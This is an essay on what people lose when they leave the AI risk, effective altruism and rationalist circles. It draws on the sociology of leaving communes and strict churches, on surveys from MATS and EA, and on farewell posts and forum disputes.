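# The costs of leaving the AI risk community

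## Who counts as leaving the AI risk community?

The AI risk community is a loose network of people who think artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and who treat preventing it as one of the most important things anyone can do. Their central fear is that an AI system better than people at most intellectual work could pursue goals its makers did not intend and outplan anyone who tried to stop it. People might then permanently lose control of their future. Members disagree widely about how likely this is and how soon it could happen. Many also worry about people using powerful AI to build weapons or seize power.

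Most of the network comes from three overlapping groups. AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend (which the field calls alignment), how to test the systems for dangerous abilities, and what governments should do about them. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it has come to give AI risk high priority. The rationalists are a community that formed around LessWrong, a website for essays on clear thinking, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before it was widely used. Nobody keeps a membership list, and many people belong to only one of these groups. Some safety researchers want nothing to do with the other two.

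### How the circles overlap

The overlap is easiest to see in how people enter the field. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has a team that funds programmes to bring people in. In 2023 the team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most shaped their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) reports that a quarter put a university group among their top four influences. A fifth named 80,000 Hours, a careers service that came out of EA, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. Sixty per cent named at least one organisation or programme that Bergal's own team was funding. That last figure is probably too high, since the team found some respondents through groups it funded and the respondents knew who was asking. But even a much lower figure would mean that one funder's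 grantees had influenced many of these careers.

Bergal also collected life stories that show how friendships turn into jobs. Adam Kaufman joined a Harvard reading group on AI safety and made most of his close friends there. At one of the group's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, and he thinks a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub probably got him his current job at Redwood. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, found the rationalists at 14 through Harry Potter fan fiction, made friends in the EA group at Cambridge, and took AI safety seriously as a career after a call with 80,000 Hours. Bergal chose these people to make a case for recruitment, so the sample isn't random and wouldn't include someone who joined alone and later left.

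These circles also share funding and workspace. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a Berkeley research centre called Constellation where several safety organisations have desks, and MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. MATS offers its 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend, housing and meals for twelve weeks. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host says the programme's roughly 446 alumni work at nearly every AI safety organisation one can name. Personal connections also affect hiring, at least in places. Some of the people Ben West (2021) interviewed for *Retention in EA* complained of a "trust culture", in which EA organisations prefer candidates they already know or whom someone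 they trust has vetted.

In the AI risk community, one person can be a friend, a former mentor, a colleague, a referee on the next grant application and sometimes a housemate. In most professions these are separate people, so a quarrel with one doesn't affect relations with the others.

### Four changes that look alike

"She left AI safety" can describe at least four different things:

- Doubting the risk. A researcher at a safety institute comes to think that catastrophe is very unlikely, tells nobody, and goes on doing the same job.
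- Taking capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI systems more able, as distinct from work meant to make them safe. The researchers who left the AI forecasting group Epoch AI to found the company Mechanize are a much-argued case.
- Leaving the social scene while keeping the belief. Mjreard (2025), in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, describes people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety.
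- Staying as a critic. A commenter under Bergal's post wrote that "most current alignment work is useless", while arguing that newcomers could do a lot of good by explaining the stakes to people.

The doubter in the first example has changed her mind about the belief that defines the community, but nobody can tell. The people in Mjreard's account still fear AI as much as before, though they have changed their label and perhaps the company they keep. Jobs are just as poor a guide to belief as labels. One MATS graduate, by then a postdoctoral researcher on other topics, told the programme that they still thought about alignment in their spare time. Anyone counting departures from CVs would include this graduate and miss the departure at the safety institute.

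"Leaver" here means anyone who gives up the belief, the work or the community. A critic who keeps all three is not a leaver but may face some of the same disapproval.

### Why a job at Anthropic is hard to classify

The community disagrees about where capabilities work begins, even though it sounds like the easiest of the four to spot. The arguments tend to focus on the large AI companies, above all Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models in the world and also employs many people to make such models safe.

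People who count a job at Anthropic as safety work argue that researchers need access to the strongest models to study their dangers, and that if someone will build these systems anyway, it should be a company that takes the danger seriously. Others reply that every strong model from Anthropic gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and that safety research helps to sell the product. On this view, a researcher who joins Anthropic speeds up the thing she fears, even if she works on a safety team. Both views appear on Bergal's page. The post lists Anthropic's safety teams alongside Redwood and the British government's AI Security Institute as places that do AI safety work. A commenter hopes that recent recruitment will not send many new employees to the labs, and calls that "a plus not a minus".

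MATS ran into the same difficulty when it surveyed its alumni in 2024. Those on safety teams at the big AI companies generally ticked the box for alignment work, but MATS noted that some had also ticked the one for capabilities. MATS listed three alumni under capabilities and printed their own descriptions of their jobs. One was on the "pretraining team at Anthropic". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and gains much of its ability, so this is capabilities work on almost any definition. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at the same company, which is both. The third worked at a business incubator on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which is not obviously capabilities work at all.

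If the people doing these jobs cannot classify them clearly, their friends will not be able to either. When two people take the same job at Anthropic, one person's friends can congratulate them while the other's treat them as having changed sides.

### Exit cost, and the choice between leaving and speaking up

An exit cost is anything a person loses by leaving that they would have kept by staying. If a researcher's grant was going to run out in June anyway, its loss is not a cost of quitting in May. A gain elsewhere does not cancel a loss. A leaver who doubles her salary but loses her closest friends has still incurred an exit cost, even if she thinks leaving was worth it.

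Broken friendships can also lead people to leave. One of West's interviewees suggested that when heavily involved people drop out of EA, conflict with another person is almost always part of the reason. If that is right, some of the broken friendships that seem to result from a departure came before it and contributed to it. People describing their departure afterwards may not distinguish between friendships that ended because they left and those that contributed to their leaving.

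The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book on how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaint or argument, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that discourages exit and gives voice a chance to work. Hirschman thought that easy exit tends to weaken voice. When the parents who care most about a failing public school can move their children to a private one, the school loses the people who would have complained loudest.

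In a later essay, *Exit Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that his original scheme had treated exit as generally involving no sacrifice unless loyalty was present, and voice as typically taking time, effort and sometimes money. That fits a shopper changing brands much better than someone who can lose friends and a livelihood by leaving. On Hirschman's reasoning, people who cannot easily leave a group should argue more inside it, because they have a strong reason to improve it. This works only if arguing is safe. If open critics risk losing the same friends and funding as leavers, the safest choice is to stay and say nothing.

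According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Hirschman held that groups people join for their ideas tend to brand those who leave as defectors. In the entry's account, some members who disagree keep quiet and stay, some object openly, and some leave once objecting has failed. The quiet ones are the hardest to study. These choices can also combine, since a person can leave silently or publish a long essay on the way out.

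### What "apostate" means

Essays about leaving also use the harsher word "apostate", which ordinarily means someone who has renounced a religion. The sociologist David Bromley defined it more narrowly in his chapter *The Social Construction of Contested Exit Roles* (1998), which distinguishes three kinds of disputed departure. A defector negotiates the terms of departure with the organisation and leaves quietly. A whistleblower takes evidence about particular practices to an outside regulator, often hoping to remain a member. An apostate switches loyalties completely, joins the group's opponents and speaks publicly against it.

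Bromley linked these roles to how much opposition an organisation faces from the society around it. Defectors tend to come from trusted bodies such as mainline churches and colleges, whistleblowers from businesses and other organisations with a moderate number of opponents, and apostates from groups that opponents have successfully portrayed as dangerous. Apostates typically tell a story of captivity, in which an innocent person falls under the group's power, suffers, escapes, and warns the public.

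Few people who leave the AI risk community are apostates in Bromley's sense, which would require them to join an organised opposition and campaign against former colleagues. A researcher who moves to an AI company and never mentions the subject again does not qualify, nor does one who publishes a careful argument that the risk is small. Bromley's scheme also fits awkwardly in one respect, because the community is a network without a membership list and has nobody with whom a defector could negotiate the terms of leaving.

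The word "apostate" does damage even where the definition applies. *Ex-Mormon Narratives and Pastoral Apologetics* (2013), an article about people who leave the Mormon church, concludes that vocal ex-Mormons meet the sociological definition but hesitates to call them apostates because of the word's "extremely negative connotations" among Latter-day Saints. Applied to an AI researcher, the word casts the person who left as a traitor and implies that those who stayed belong to something like a sect.

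### How common departures are

Nobody appears to have counted how many people stop believing in AI risk. There is some evidence about jobs, mostly from MATS, and some about whether people stay in EA.

The 2024 MATS survey covered graduates of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 people who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are not aligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was in capabilities work. MATS first published that figure as 7%, then corrected it because it had included two people who had not finished a programme in the period and two who replied after the cut-off for the statistics. Including the two late replies gives three people in 74, or about 4%.

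The bigger uncertainty is about the people who never replied. The response rate was 46%, so roughly 85 graduates are missing, and any who went on to build more powerful models may not want to tell a safety programme. If one in ten of the missing graduates had gone on to build such models, the share for the whole group would be about 6%.

Later figures do not settle it. In a recruiting notice for its summer 2026 programme, MATS reports that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. The notice does not break down the remaining fifth, who might be studying, looking for work, doing something unrelated or training models at an AI company. The share in capabilities work could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to nearly 20%. The lower half of that range seems more likely, but that is a guess. Any figure would also describe only people who had competed for a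 place on a safety programme, and they are presumably keener than most.

The evidence on people leaving EA is weaker. West, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked about twenty people, mostly organisers of local groups, why others leave. Eleven said that people leave because they cannot find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, conflict with other members or disagreement about causes. Seven mentioned a big event such as a move or a baby, and five mentioned burnout or poor mental health. Only one interviewee brought up disagreement over which causes matter, the category that would most naturally include a loss of belief in AI risk. When asked why people stay, twelve named friends and community, and six named moral motivation.

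West estimated that there were 1,500 to 2,500 highly engaged effective altruists at the time. His best guess, with "wide error bars", was that EA kept its members slightly better than the US civil rights movement or large American religious programmes for high-school students, and possibly slightly worse than vegetarianism. He gave no annual rate of departure. The team behind the EA Survey commented under the post that about 18% of respondents in 2019 said their interest in EA had fallen over the previous year. People who had already left were unlikely to take the survey.

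None of this measures whether people changed their minds about AI. MATS asked its graduates what they were doing, and an engineer on a pretraining team may be as frightened of AI as anyone at Redwood. West's organisers were reporting other people's motives, and a friend who had lost faith in the project might well have told them she was busy with her baby. Many members of the movement also care mainly about poverty or animals, so their reasons for leaving may have had little to do with AI. Direct surveys of what members believe come closer, but they too depend on people answering honestly.

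## What does research on leaving demanding groups show?

Sociologists have studied departures from communes, convents and strict churches for more than half a century, and far more closely than anyone has studied departures from AI safety. Much of this work began with the question of why people stay for decades in groups that ask them to give up money, pleasures and old friends.

### What holds people in

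In *Commitment and Social Organization*, Rosabeth Moss Kanter (1968) compared nine nineteenth-century American communes that lasted at least 25 years with 21 that broke up sooner, and listed the practices that distinguished the longer-lived ones. In her account, people stay because they would lose too much by leaving, because they love the other members, or because they have come to hold the group's rules as their own. Marcum (1977), in *Commitment in Religious Communities of Women*, a thesis on why American nuns remained in their orders, summarizes the first reason as "cost more to leave than to stay". About a fifth of the sisters who answered Marcum's survey gave loyalty to the community as one of their reasons for staying.

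Kanter thought that each kind of commitment needed one process to loosen a member's ties outside and another to tighten ties inside. She named six in all:

- Sacrifice is the price of membership. Communes asked people to give up alcohol, tobacco, meat, coffee or sex.
- Investment means putting in property and labour that a leaver cannot take back out.
- Renunciation limits relationships with outsiders, and sometimes also with couples and cliques inside the group.
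- Communion replaces those relationships with shared work, rituals and frequent meetings.
- Mortification wears down a member's private identity through confession and mutual criticism.
- Transcendence, which Kanter called surrender in 1968, supplies a new identity through an ideology or a revered leader.

*Group Mechanisms and Group Cohesion* (Twaddle, 1982) reports Kanter's finding that 57% of long-lived communes had special terms for outsiders, while none of the short-lived ones did. Members spent more than two-thirds of the day together in 63% of the long-lived communes and 23% of the short-lived ones. The percentages for long-lived communes are based on nine communes at most, so each represents four or five communes.

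Sacrifice and investment keep members from leaving in different ways. A member who has gone without coffee for ten years has already made that sacrifice, and leaving does not add to it. Kanter argued that sacrifice works psychologically. The more people give up for something, the more they value it, because otherwise they would have to admit that they gave it up for nothing. Twaddle supports this with a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, in which volunteers who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group rated its dull conversation more highly than volunteers who got in easily. Investment does not depend on self-deception. A member who signed her farm over to the commune can go on living from it only if she stays, so losing the farm is an exit cost in the strict sense.

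In 1960 the sociologist Howard Becker used the term "side bet" for a more general version of this. A person makes a side bet by linking some outside interest to a course of action, so that changing course would damage that interest too. In one of his examples, a house buyer proves to the seller that he has bet a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000, so going higher would cost him the bet as well as the extra money. Most side bets are less deliberate. A man pays into his employer's pension fund for years, then finds when a better job comes up that he cannot afford to move. *Taking the Pledge* (1987), an observational study of Alcoholics Anonymous, combines Becker's idea with Kanter's and describes commitment as a funnel, in which the organisation asks for more as people put more in, so that nobody has to agree to everything at once.

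Kanter's comparison has serious weaknesses. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) collects the objections, several of them from the anthropologist Jonathan Andelson. Kanter counted practices without measuring how strongly each one bound people. She also classed a commune as celibate even if it was celibate for only part of its history. This matters because a commune that survives for 80 years has far more time to adopt rules than one that fails after three, and some of the rules may be a result of survival.

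The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki studied American communes of the 1960s and 1970s. He found that the best single predictor of whether someone left was how often other members named that person as someone they loved. Those named more often were less likely to leave.

### Why a strange rule can help a group

In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone explained groups' burdensome demands without assuming that members are irrational. He treated religion as a club good, which each member enjoys more when the others take part more. Such a club attracts free riders, who enjoy the singing and accept help with moving house but contribute little. Leaders can't measure sincerity, but they can require something visible and awkward, such as wearing odd clothes or abstaining from alcohol.

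Suppose a club has ten members, each with ten free hours a week. For every hour the average member gives, everyone in the club gets $5 worth of company and help. An hour spent elsewhere is worth $10. Five devoted members value their enjoyment of an hour of club work at $12, on top of the shared benefit, so they give all ten hours. The other five don't enjoy the work at all and give the minimum of two.

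The average is six hours, so the shared benefit is $30 each. A half-hearted member also gets $80 from his eight hours outside, for a total of $110. If he quit, his ten hours outside would be worth $100, so he stays.

Now the club makes everyone wear strange clothes and give up drink. Strangers keep their distance and parties are less fun, so an hour outside the club is worth only $6 to a member. The half-hearted member's total drops to $78, so he leaves for the $100 he can get elsewhere. The other four half-hearted members leave too, because even the last of them would get only about $91 by staying. The average time spent on the club rises to ten hours, and the shared benefit rises to $50. A devoted member now gets $170, up from $150. The clothes produce nothing themselves, but they don't reduce her total because she spends no time outside the club.

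The rule can also change people who stay. A waverer might value club work at $7 an hour. He preferred his life outside when an hour there was worth $10 to him, but under the rule it is worth only $6, so he prefers the club. If he stays and gives all ten hours, he gets $120, more than he would get by leaving. Iannaccone's summary, as quoted in Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008), is that people must "participate fully or not at all".

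In this simple version, doubters leave. Suppose one of the five devoted members loses her faith and stops enjoying the work. If she stays and does the minimum, she gets $42 in shared benefit and $48 from outside, or $90 in total. Leaving is worth $100, so she leaves. This assumes that an hour outside is worth $10 to her once she has left, which may not be true after fifteen years in the club. If her old friends have drifted away and an hour outside is still worth only $6, leaving gets her $60, so she stays, does the minimum and says nothing. Once Becker's side bets are included, the demands that deter half-hearted newcomers can also discourage long-time members from leaving after they lose their commitment.

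Iannaccone and three other economists later tested the screening idea in a laboratory. They designed the experiment to exclude ideology, intense relationships and every other special feature of sects, according to the Oxford University Press blog (2013). Participants could join groups that reduced the return on money they kept for themselves. Free riders tended to avoid those groups, and the people who joined contributed more to the common pot. So a pointless financial penalty can screen out free riders even without a shared ideology. The experiment is limited as evidence about leaving, because the participants had no long friendships to lose.

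### Does it work without religion?

Most of the AI risk community is secular, so it matters whether costly demands also hold secular groups together. Iannaccone meant his model to cover such groups. The most direct historical test, *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003), uses records of the constraints and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, imposed on their members. The religious communes demanded more than twice as much on average, and those that demanded more tended to last longer. Among the secular communes, the number of demands had no clear relation to how long they lasted.

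Sosis and Bressler suggest that religious belief makes a group's demands harder to dispute. If God forbids coffee, the ban needs no practical justification, but a secular commune has to give a reason, and a member who finds the reason poor will resent the rule. If they are right, a secular group gains little from demanding a lot of its members, and a group that prides itself on questioning everything may gain the least.

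Their result may partly reflect other things the religious communes had in common. Many were made up of German-speaking immigrants who shared a home region as well as a creed. The sociologist John Hall reanalysed Kanter's communes in 1988 and found that shared ethnic background was strongly related to commitment. Kanter's original data also can't separate the effect of strictness from that of faith, because all her long-lived communes were religious.

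The evidence from modern communes is less clear. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, traced 454 American communes from a 1995 directory to see which still existed in 2000. Of the religious communes, 86% had survived, against 78% of the rest. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for size, age, land ownership and several other features. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving. Neither a joining fee nor income sharing had a significant effect.

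That is weaker evidence against Iannaccone than it looks. Missing answers cut the final analysis to 233 communes, few of which had failed, and the estimates are rough. In that analysis, religion still raised the odds of survival by about half, a joining fee roughly doubled them, and income sharing more than halved them, but any of these results could be due to chance. Bader and colleagues also dropped 96 communes that they could not trace, many of which had probably folded. The directory accepted only groups that let members leave, so the data excluded the groups that were hardest to leave.

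Rubin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a commune's success by whether its members think it is working, not by whether it survives. They surveyed 215 present-day communities, usually through one representative each, and found that how a community makes decisions mattered most. But every item on their satisfaction scale was about the decision-making process, so the questions nearly guaranteed this result.

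The evidence that sacrifice by itself binds people to a secular group is therefore weak. There is better evidence that people stay because of friendships and because of property they cannot take with them, and neither of these depends on religion.

### How people leave

Helen Rose Ebaugh was a nun before she became a sociologist. For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), she interviewed 185 people who had left a role central to their lives, including former nuns, doctors, police officers, prisoners and alcoholics, as well as people who had divorced. She found a common sequence in their stories.

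In Ebaugh's account, leaving begins with doubt, which may come from a change in the organisation, exhaustion, or a falling-out with someone. Doubters tend to drop hints, and the replies matter a great deal. A friend who says everyone feels this way at times can make the doubt go away, while one who agrees can make it grow. Next, the person compares other lives with the present one and begins to rehearse one of them, perhaps by making friends outside. Then comes a turning point, which can be a major event, a trivial last straw, or an excuse that lets the person announce a decision already half made. Many of Ebaugh's interviewees described a kind of vacuum afterwards, when they had left their old world but did not yet belong to a new one.

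The last stage in Ebaugh's account is learning to be an "ex". Other people still treat a former nun as a former nun, and for years she still reacts like a nun in small ways. Divorced people and retired police officers have the same trouble. Ebaugh treated being an ex as a role of its own because a former nun is in a different position from someone who was never a nun, even if the two now live identical lives.

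All 185 of Ebaugh's interviewees had already completed the process of leaving. The book omits people who doubted for a while and then settled down again, so it can't be used to estimate how often doubt leads to departure. The interviewees may also have remembered events in a neater order than they happened. Ebaugh's account of the early stage is still useful because it describes how doubters learn from friends whether their doubts are reasonable, which they can do only if they let their friends see those doubts.

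### Health after leaving a strict religion

Interviews with people who have left a group don't show whether their troubles are typical. Christopher Scheitle and Amy Adamczyk avoided part of this problem in *High-cost Religion, Religious Switching, and Health* (2010) by using the General Social Survey, which covers many topics besides religion and draws on random samples of American adults. Using more than 30,000 responses from 1972 to 2006, they compared people who grew up in strict, exclusive groups, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Latter-day Saints, with people who grew up in other traditions, and looked at who had stayed and who had left.

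About 40% of people who stayed in a strict religious group said their health was excellent, compared with about 25% of those who had left one for another religion. Those who stayed also reported better health than people who stayed in other traditions, while those who left strict groups reported worse health than people who left other traditions.

Losing friends and support could explain this, and so could taking up smoking and drinking after leaving a group that forbids them. But people may also become ill before they leave. A person with depression may stop going to services, and someone whose prayers for recovery go unanswered may stop believing. Respondents took the survey only once, so it cannot show which came first, and only a small number of them had left a strict group. Even so, nobody in the sample volunteered because of a grievance, which makes the survey better evidence than most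 in this field.

### What shunning does

Jehovah's Witnesses have an explicit rule that members are supposed to stop socialising with any baptised member who is expelled or formally resigns, including close relatives who live in another household. In 2024 the leadership relaxed the rule slightly, so members may now briefly greet many expelled people at meetings. Since Witnesses also discourage close friendships with outsiders, someone who leaves formally can lose almost everyone at once. Some avoid this by gradually attending less until people stop expecting them.

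Heather Ransom, Rebecca Monk and Derek Heim interviewed a handful of former Jehovah's Witnesses for *Grieving the Living* (2021). The interviewees described the experience as a social death, in which they mourned living parents and children who would not speak to them. Rosie Luther interviewed about twenty former members for *What Happens to Those Who Exit Jehovah's Witnesses* (2023) and reported lasting loneliness, feelings of worthlessness, distrust of other people and trouble finding work. Women often described further difficulties, which they attributed to the organisation's teaching about women's place.

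Studies like these usually recruit people through networks of former members. Someone who drifted away, stayed on good terms with her family and rarely thinks about the group has little reason to join such a network or answer a researcher's advertisement. Neither study had a comparison group of people who stayed, or of people who left without a formal break. The studies show how much shunning can harm a person, but not how common that harm is among all leavers, or how much of it comes from the shunning rather than from losing the faith or from whatever made the person want to leave.

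### Clergy who stopped believing and stayed

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the clinical social worker Linda LaScola studied clergy who had lost their faith but stayed in their jobs. For *Preachers Who Are Not Believers* (2010), LaScola held long confidential interviews with five working Protestant ministers in the United States, all men, three from liberal denominations and two from conservative ones. Hardly anyone around them knew that they no longer believed.

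Money and housing came up repeatedly, especially with the two conservatives. Both had families, no training for other work, and communities that would take the news badly. One said he would give notice within the week if someone gave him enough money to pay off his house. The other thought of leading worship as playing a role. The liberal ministers could say "God" and mean something like love or the best in people, and their congregations could interpret the word as they liked. That made staying more comfortable, but it also made it hard to tell whether these ministers had stopped believing at all.

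Dennett and LaScola did not estimate how many clergy privately lack the beliefs their congregations expect of them, and five interviews would be too few to do so. They also needed ministers willing to confide in a stranger, so their sample probably overrepresents those who were distressed about their situation. LaScola later interviewed about thirty more people for the book *Caught in the Pulpit* (2013). Their stories were similar, but they don't show how common the situation is either. The original five cases do show that a person can lead a community in public every week for years without believing what its members think he believes.

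### What carries over to the AI risk community

The findings on shunning apply least to the AI risk community. Shunning requires a list of members, an authority that can expel them and a rule that the rest obey, and the community has none of these. If a researcher's friends drop her, each has decided to do so individually. Most people in the community also joined as students or adults, and their parents and siblings never belonged, so they can lose friends by leaving but are unlikely to lose their families. Studies of Jehovah's Witnesses are therefore a poor guide to the usual harm from leaving, and the health gap that Scheitle and Adamczyk found probably overstates that harm too, because the people in their data grew up in the groups studied.

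The AI risk community also has no creed to recite. Rationalists in particular admire people who say in public that they were wrong, and essays explaining a change of mind are common on LessWrong. This must make some changes of mind easier. Someone who lowers her estimate of catastrophe from 30% to 10% may well be praised for it. It is less clear that she would be praised for deciding the whole worry was a mistake, since she would also be telling her friends that they've misspent their careers.

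Unlike the pension in Becker's example, money often gives people a reason to leave. A machine-learning engineer at a safety charity can usually earn more at a technology company. The people closest to the position of the two conservative ministers are those whose experience is worth most inside the field, such as someone who runs a training programme, organises a university group or writes policy papers for a funder concerned about extinction. Their contacts and reputation are side bets in Becker's sense, because they would be worth less in another industry.

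Iannaccone's model fits the edge of the community badly. Anyone can read LessWrong, attend a few parties and give nothing, whereas a strict church doesn't allow such partial involvement. The model fits the core somewhat better. People who turn down a much larger salary to work on safety make a visible sacrifice, which presumably keeps out some of those who don't care much. If Sosis and Bressler are right about secular groups, it is doubtful that the sacrifice also ties the people who make it to the community.

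Of Kanter's commitment mechanisms, communion applies best to the AI risk community. When friends work in the same office, go on the same retreats and sometimes share a house, their community resembles Kanter's communes more than an ordinary profession, though nobody had to design it that way. Zablocki's finding about love fits Ben West's interviews about effective altruism, in which friends and community were the most common reason for staying. Losing the belief can be painful even if every friend stays loyal. A person who thinks her work may help prevent human extinction has an unusually strong sense of purpose, and Ebaugh's vacuum is a fair description of what might follow when she stops thinking so.

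A safety researcher who privately stops believing in catastrophe has one advantage over the ministers, because much of her work is useful for other reasons. Testing whether a model will help someone break into a hospital's computers is worth doing whether or not AI could end the world, so she can keep doing it without pretending. This may also mean that her colleagues never have a reason to ask what she believes.

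## What does a person lose by leaving?

Nobody seems to have surveyed people who left the AI risk community about what they lost by leaving. The evidence is scattered across farewell posts, forum arguments, and the published terms of the grants, offices and lodgings that members use. The farewell posts are first-hand, but they come only from people willing to publish, and someone who lost a great deal may not want to discuss it in public.

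### Why deeper involvement makes doubt harder

Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist who was then on OpenAI's board, gave the fullest account of the process in 2022. She described three phases through which some people become disillusioned with EA. The first is infatuation. A newcomer feels she has finally found her people, changes career and lets older friendships lapse. If she seems promising, established members may tell her how talented she is, offer her a high salary and quickly bring her into trusted circles. The second phase is doubt. She asks about something that puzzles her and finds that some people believe it mainly because high-status members do. The third is distancing. She faces the possibility that she has wasted years and that her friends and former heroes are mistaken. Many people then gradually leave without explaining why.

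Toner's main claim is that the more someone has rebuilt their life around the movement, the more painful the second and third phases will be. At least one friend told her they felt unable to think independently about some key questions because so much of their career, social life and motivation depended on the answers. Ebaugh's sequence for former nuns and others starts with doubt, but Toner starts earlier, with enthusiasm, because what people do then causes most of the difficulty later.

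She was generalising from "at least a handful" of people she knew and writing about EA as a whole. Some of those people may never have doubted that AI is dangerous. Her own experience was gentler. She had doubts early, kept some distance afterwards, and stayed involved.

Toner advises people to keep friends, hobbies and sources of meaning outside EA, and to build new ones if they have just moved to a new city. These give people something to fall back on if they leave. She thinks they also help people who stay, since it is hard to think clearly about a movement if criticising it might mean losing everyone you rely on. The advice may be hard to follow. In *The particular loneliness of believing this is the most ...*, a newcomer to AI safety describes noticing one day that conversations with friends and family had become less meaningful, though nobody had asked them to drop anyone. Their attempts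 to explain the change sounded like a science-fiction script.

### Friends and partners

The plainest first-hand report of lost friends comes from two people who had not left the community. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released a paper arguing that research on existential risk (threats of human extinction or permanent collapse) lacked a rigorous and safe method. "We lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors", Cremer wrote on the EA Forum. The quarrels were about whether to publish, whether funders would turn against the pair and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset. More than twenty people reviewed the paper, which went through 28 versions. Some reviewers accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions and some tried to prevent publication, but many others argued with them carefully and improved the text.

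Cremer and Kemp criticized the field's methods but still thought existential risk enormously important. In Hirschman's terms, their losses came from voice (criticizing the field) rather than exit (leaving it), so a person who stops believing in the risk might fare better or worse. Cremer also didn't say in the post how many friendships ended or who ended them. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, replied that he was sorry about what they had gone through and would like to fund more in-depth criticism.

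In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, from 2022, a Finnish data scientist describes helping to organise EA Finland while remaining unconvinced about AI risk, even after two books and a course. She was afraid her friends would think badly of her, so she asked whether they would still be her friends if she decided that she didn't know, didn't want to spend more time finding out, and would assume AI safety was unimportant. They talked for a few hours, and her friends said yes. They also wanted her to stay in the group, at least unless she began actively working against AI safety.

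That was one circle of friends answering a hypothetical question to her face, and she had little contact with people who work on AI safety for a living. Still, her friends were much more relaxed about what she might believe than about what she might do, which was their one reservation.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns with the group PauseAI for a halt to AI development, applies a similar test far more strictly. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, her farewell to the EA Forum, she wrote, "If you work for an AI lab, we will not be friends". She also said she would avoid parties where she had to be nice to lab employees, though she offered to help anyone who wanted to quit. Her post is good evidence that someone can lose a friend over lab work, because she is the one ending the friendship, but poor evidence that most members would do the same. Part of her complaint was that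 most members stay friendly with lab employees. A reader who had given PauseAI $30,000 told her that writing off people like him or her was a mistake.

Elmore had also argued, in a post called "You can just leave EA", that people can leave without losing their friends. She said that people who value their friends in EA can go on being friends with them, and that friends who insist on the label aren't good ones. Elmore later said readers had downvoted the post "to hell". She is probably right that people lose little by dropping the label alone. But her general claim about friendship is hard to test, because she can always say that a friend who disappears was never a good one. She also overlooks friendships that fade without any disapproval, because two people no longer share an office or a kitchen.

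At least one friendship survived a public exit. A LessWrong writer announced on Facebook that she had quit EA, and some months later she recorded a podcast with a friend who had stayed, in which each tried to convert the other. The friend came to agree that leaving was right for the writer. The writer still considered AI safety the most important topic in EA, so they had less to disagree about than they might have.

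Some leavers also end friendships themselves. One person wrote that they had left every group chat connected with EA or the rationalists and ended many friendships after deciding that many members mainly wanted money and power. These losses are exit costs only in a weak sense, since the person no longer wanted what they lost.

No published account seems to describe a partner leaving over a change of mind about AI. This probably happens sometimes, since many couples meet through the community, but people seldom publish the reasons for a break-up.

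### Standing

A researcher's standing in AI safety depends more on what other members think of their judgement, and less on degrees and journal articles, than it does in many other fields. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes young researchers who can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the field's "ideological island". Some of them expect human-level AI within a couple of years and see no point in waiting for a journal to publish their work.

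A reputation within the community is one of Becker's side bets, though nobody has documented how much such a reputation helped people after they left. A university department hiring a lecturer in public policy may not know how to judge twenty admired essays on LessWrong.

Even people at the centre of the community can feel insecure about their standing. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, which also ran a large shared office in Berkeley for a year and a half. In messages that he and his colleague Ben Pace published in 2023 as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka said he had given in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the office, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake. He also admitted to worrying that others would exclude him from some important inner circle. Someone on a six-month grant presumably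 worries about this more.

Readers mostly responded mildly to the farewell posts. When Lila posted *Why I left EA*, a reader thanked her for her openness and called her reasons legitimate. In June 2024 a donor who had never been very active on the EA Forum posted *Why I'm leaving*, complaining that the movement had drifted from concrete projects towards speculation about future technologies. Several people replied with good wishes or said they felt the same, and one suggested following different accounts on Twitter. The harshest response was a strong downvote from a reader who thought the post merely repeated common complaints without evidence. The donor planned to keep giving to effective charities and called the loss to the forum negligible.

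That donor had never been much drawn to AI risk. A closer case is *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, whose writer had considered AI the greatest threat to humanity for about ten years. The philosophy of the physicist David Deutsch changed the writer's view. Deutsch holds that people create new explanations in a way no machine can yet copy, and the writer concluded that making today's systems larger would never produce a mind. The post mentions no lost friends or work. In the replies, readers mainly objected that the writer had used an AI model to polish the prose.

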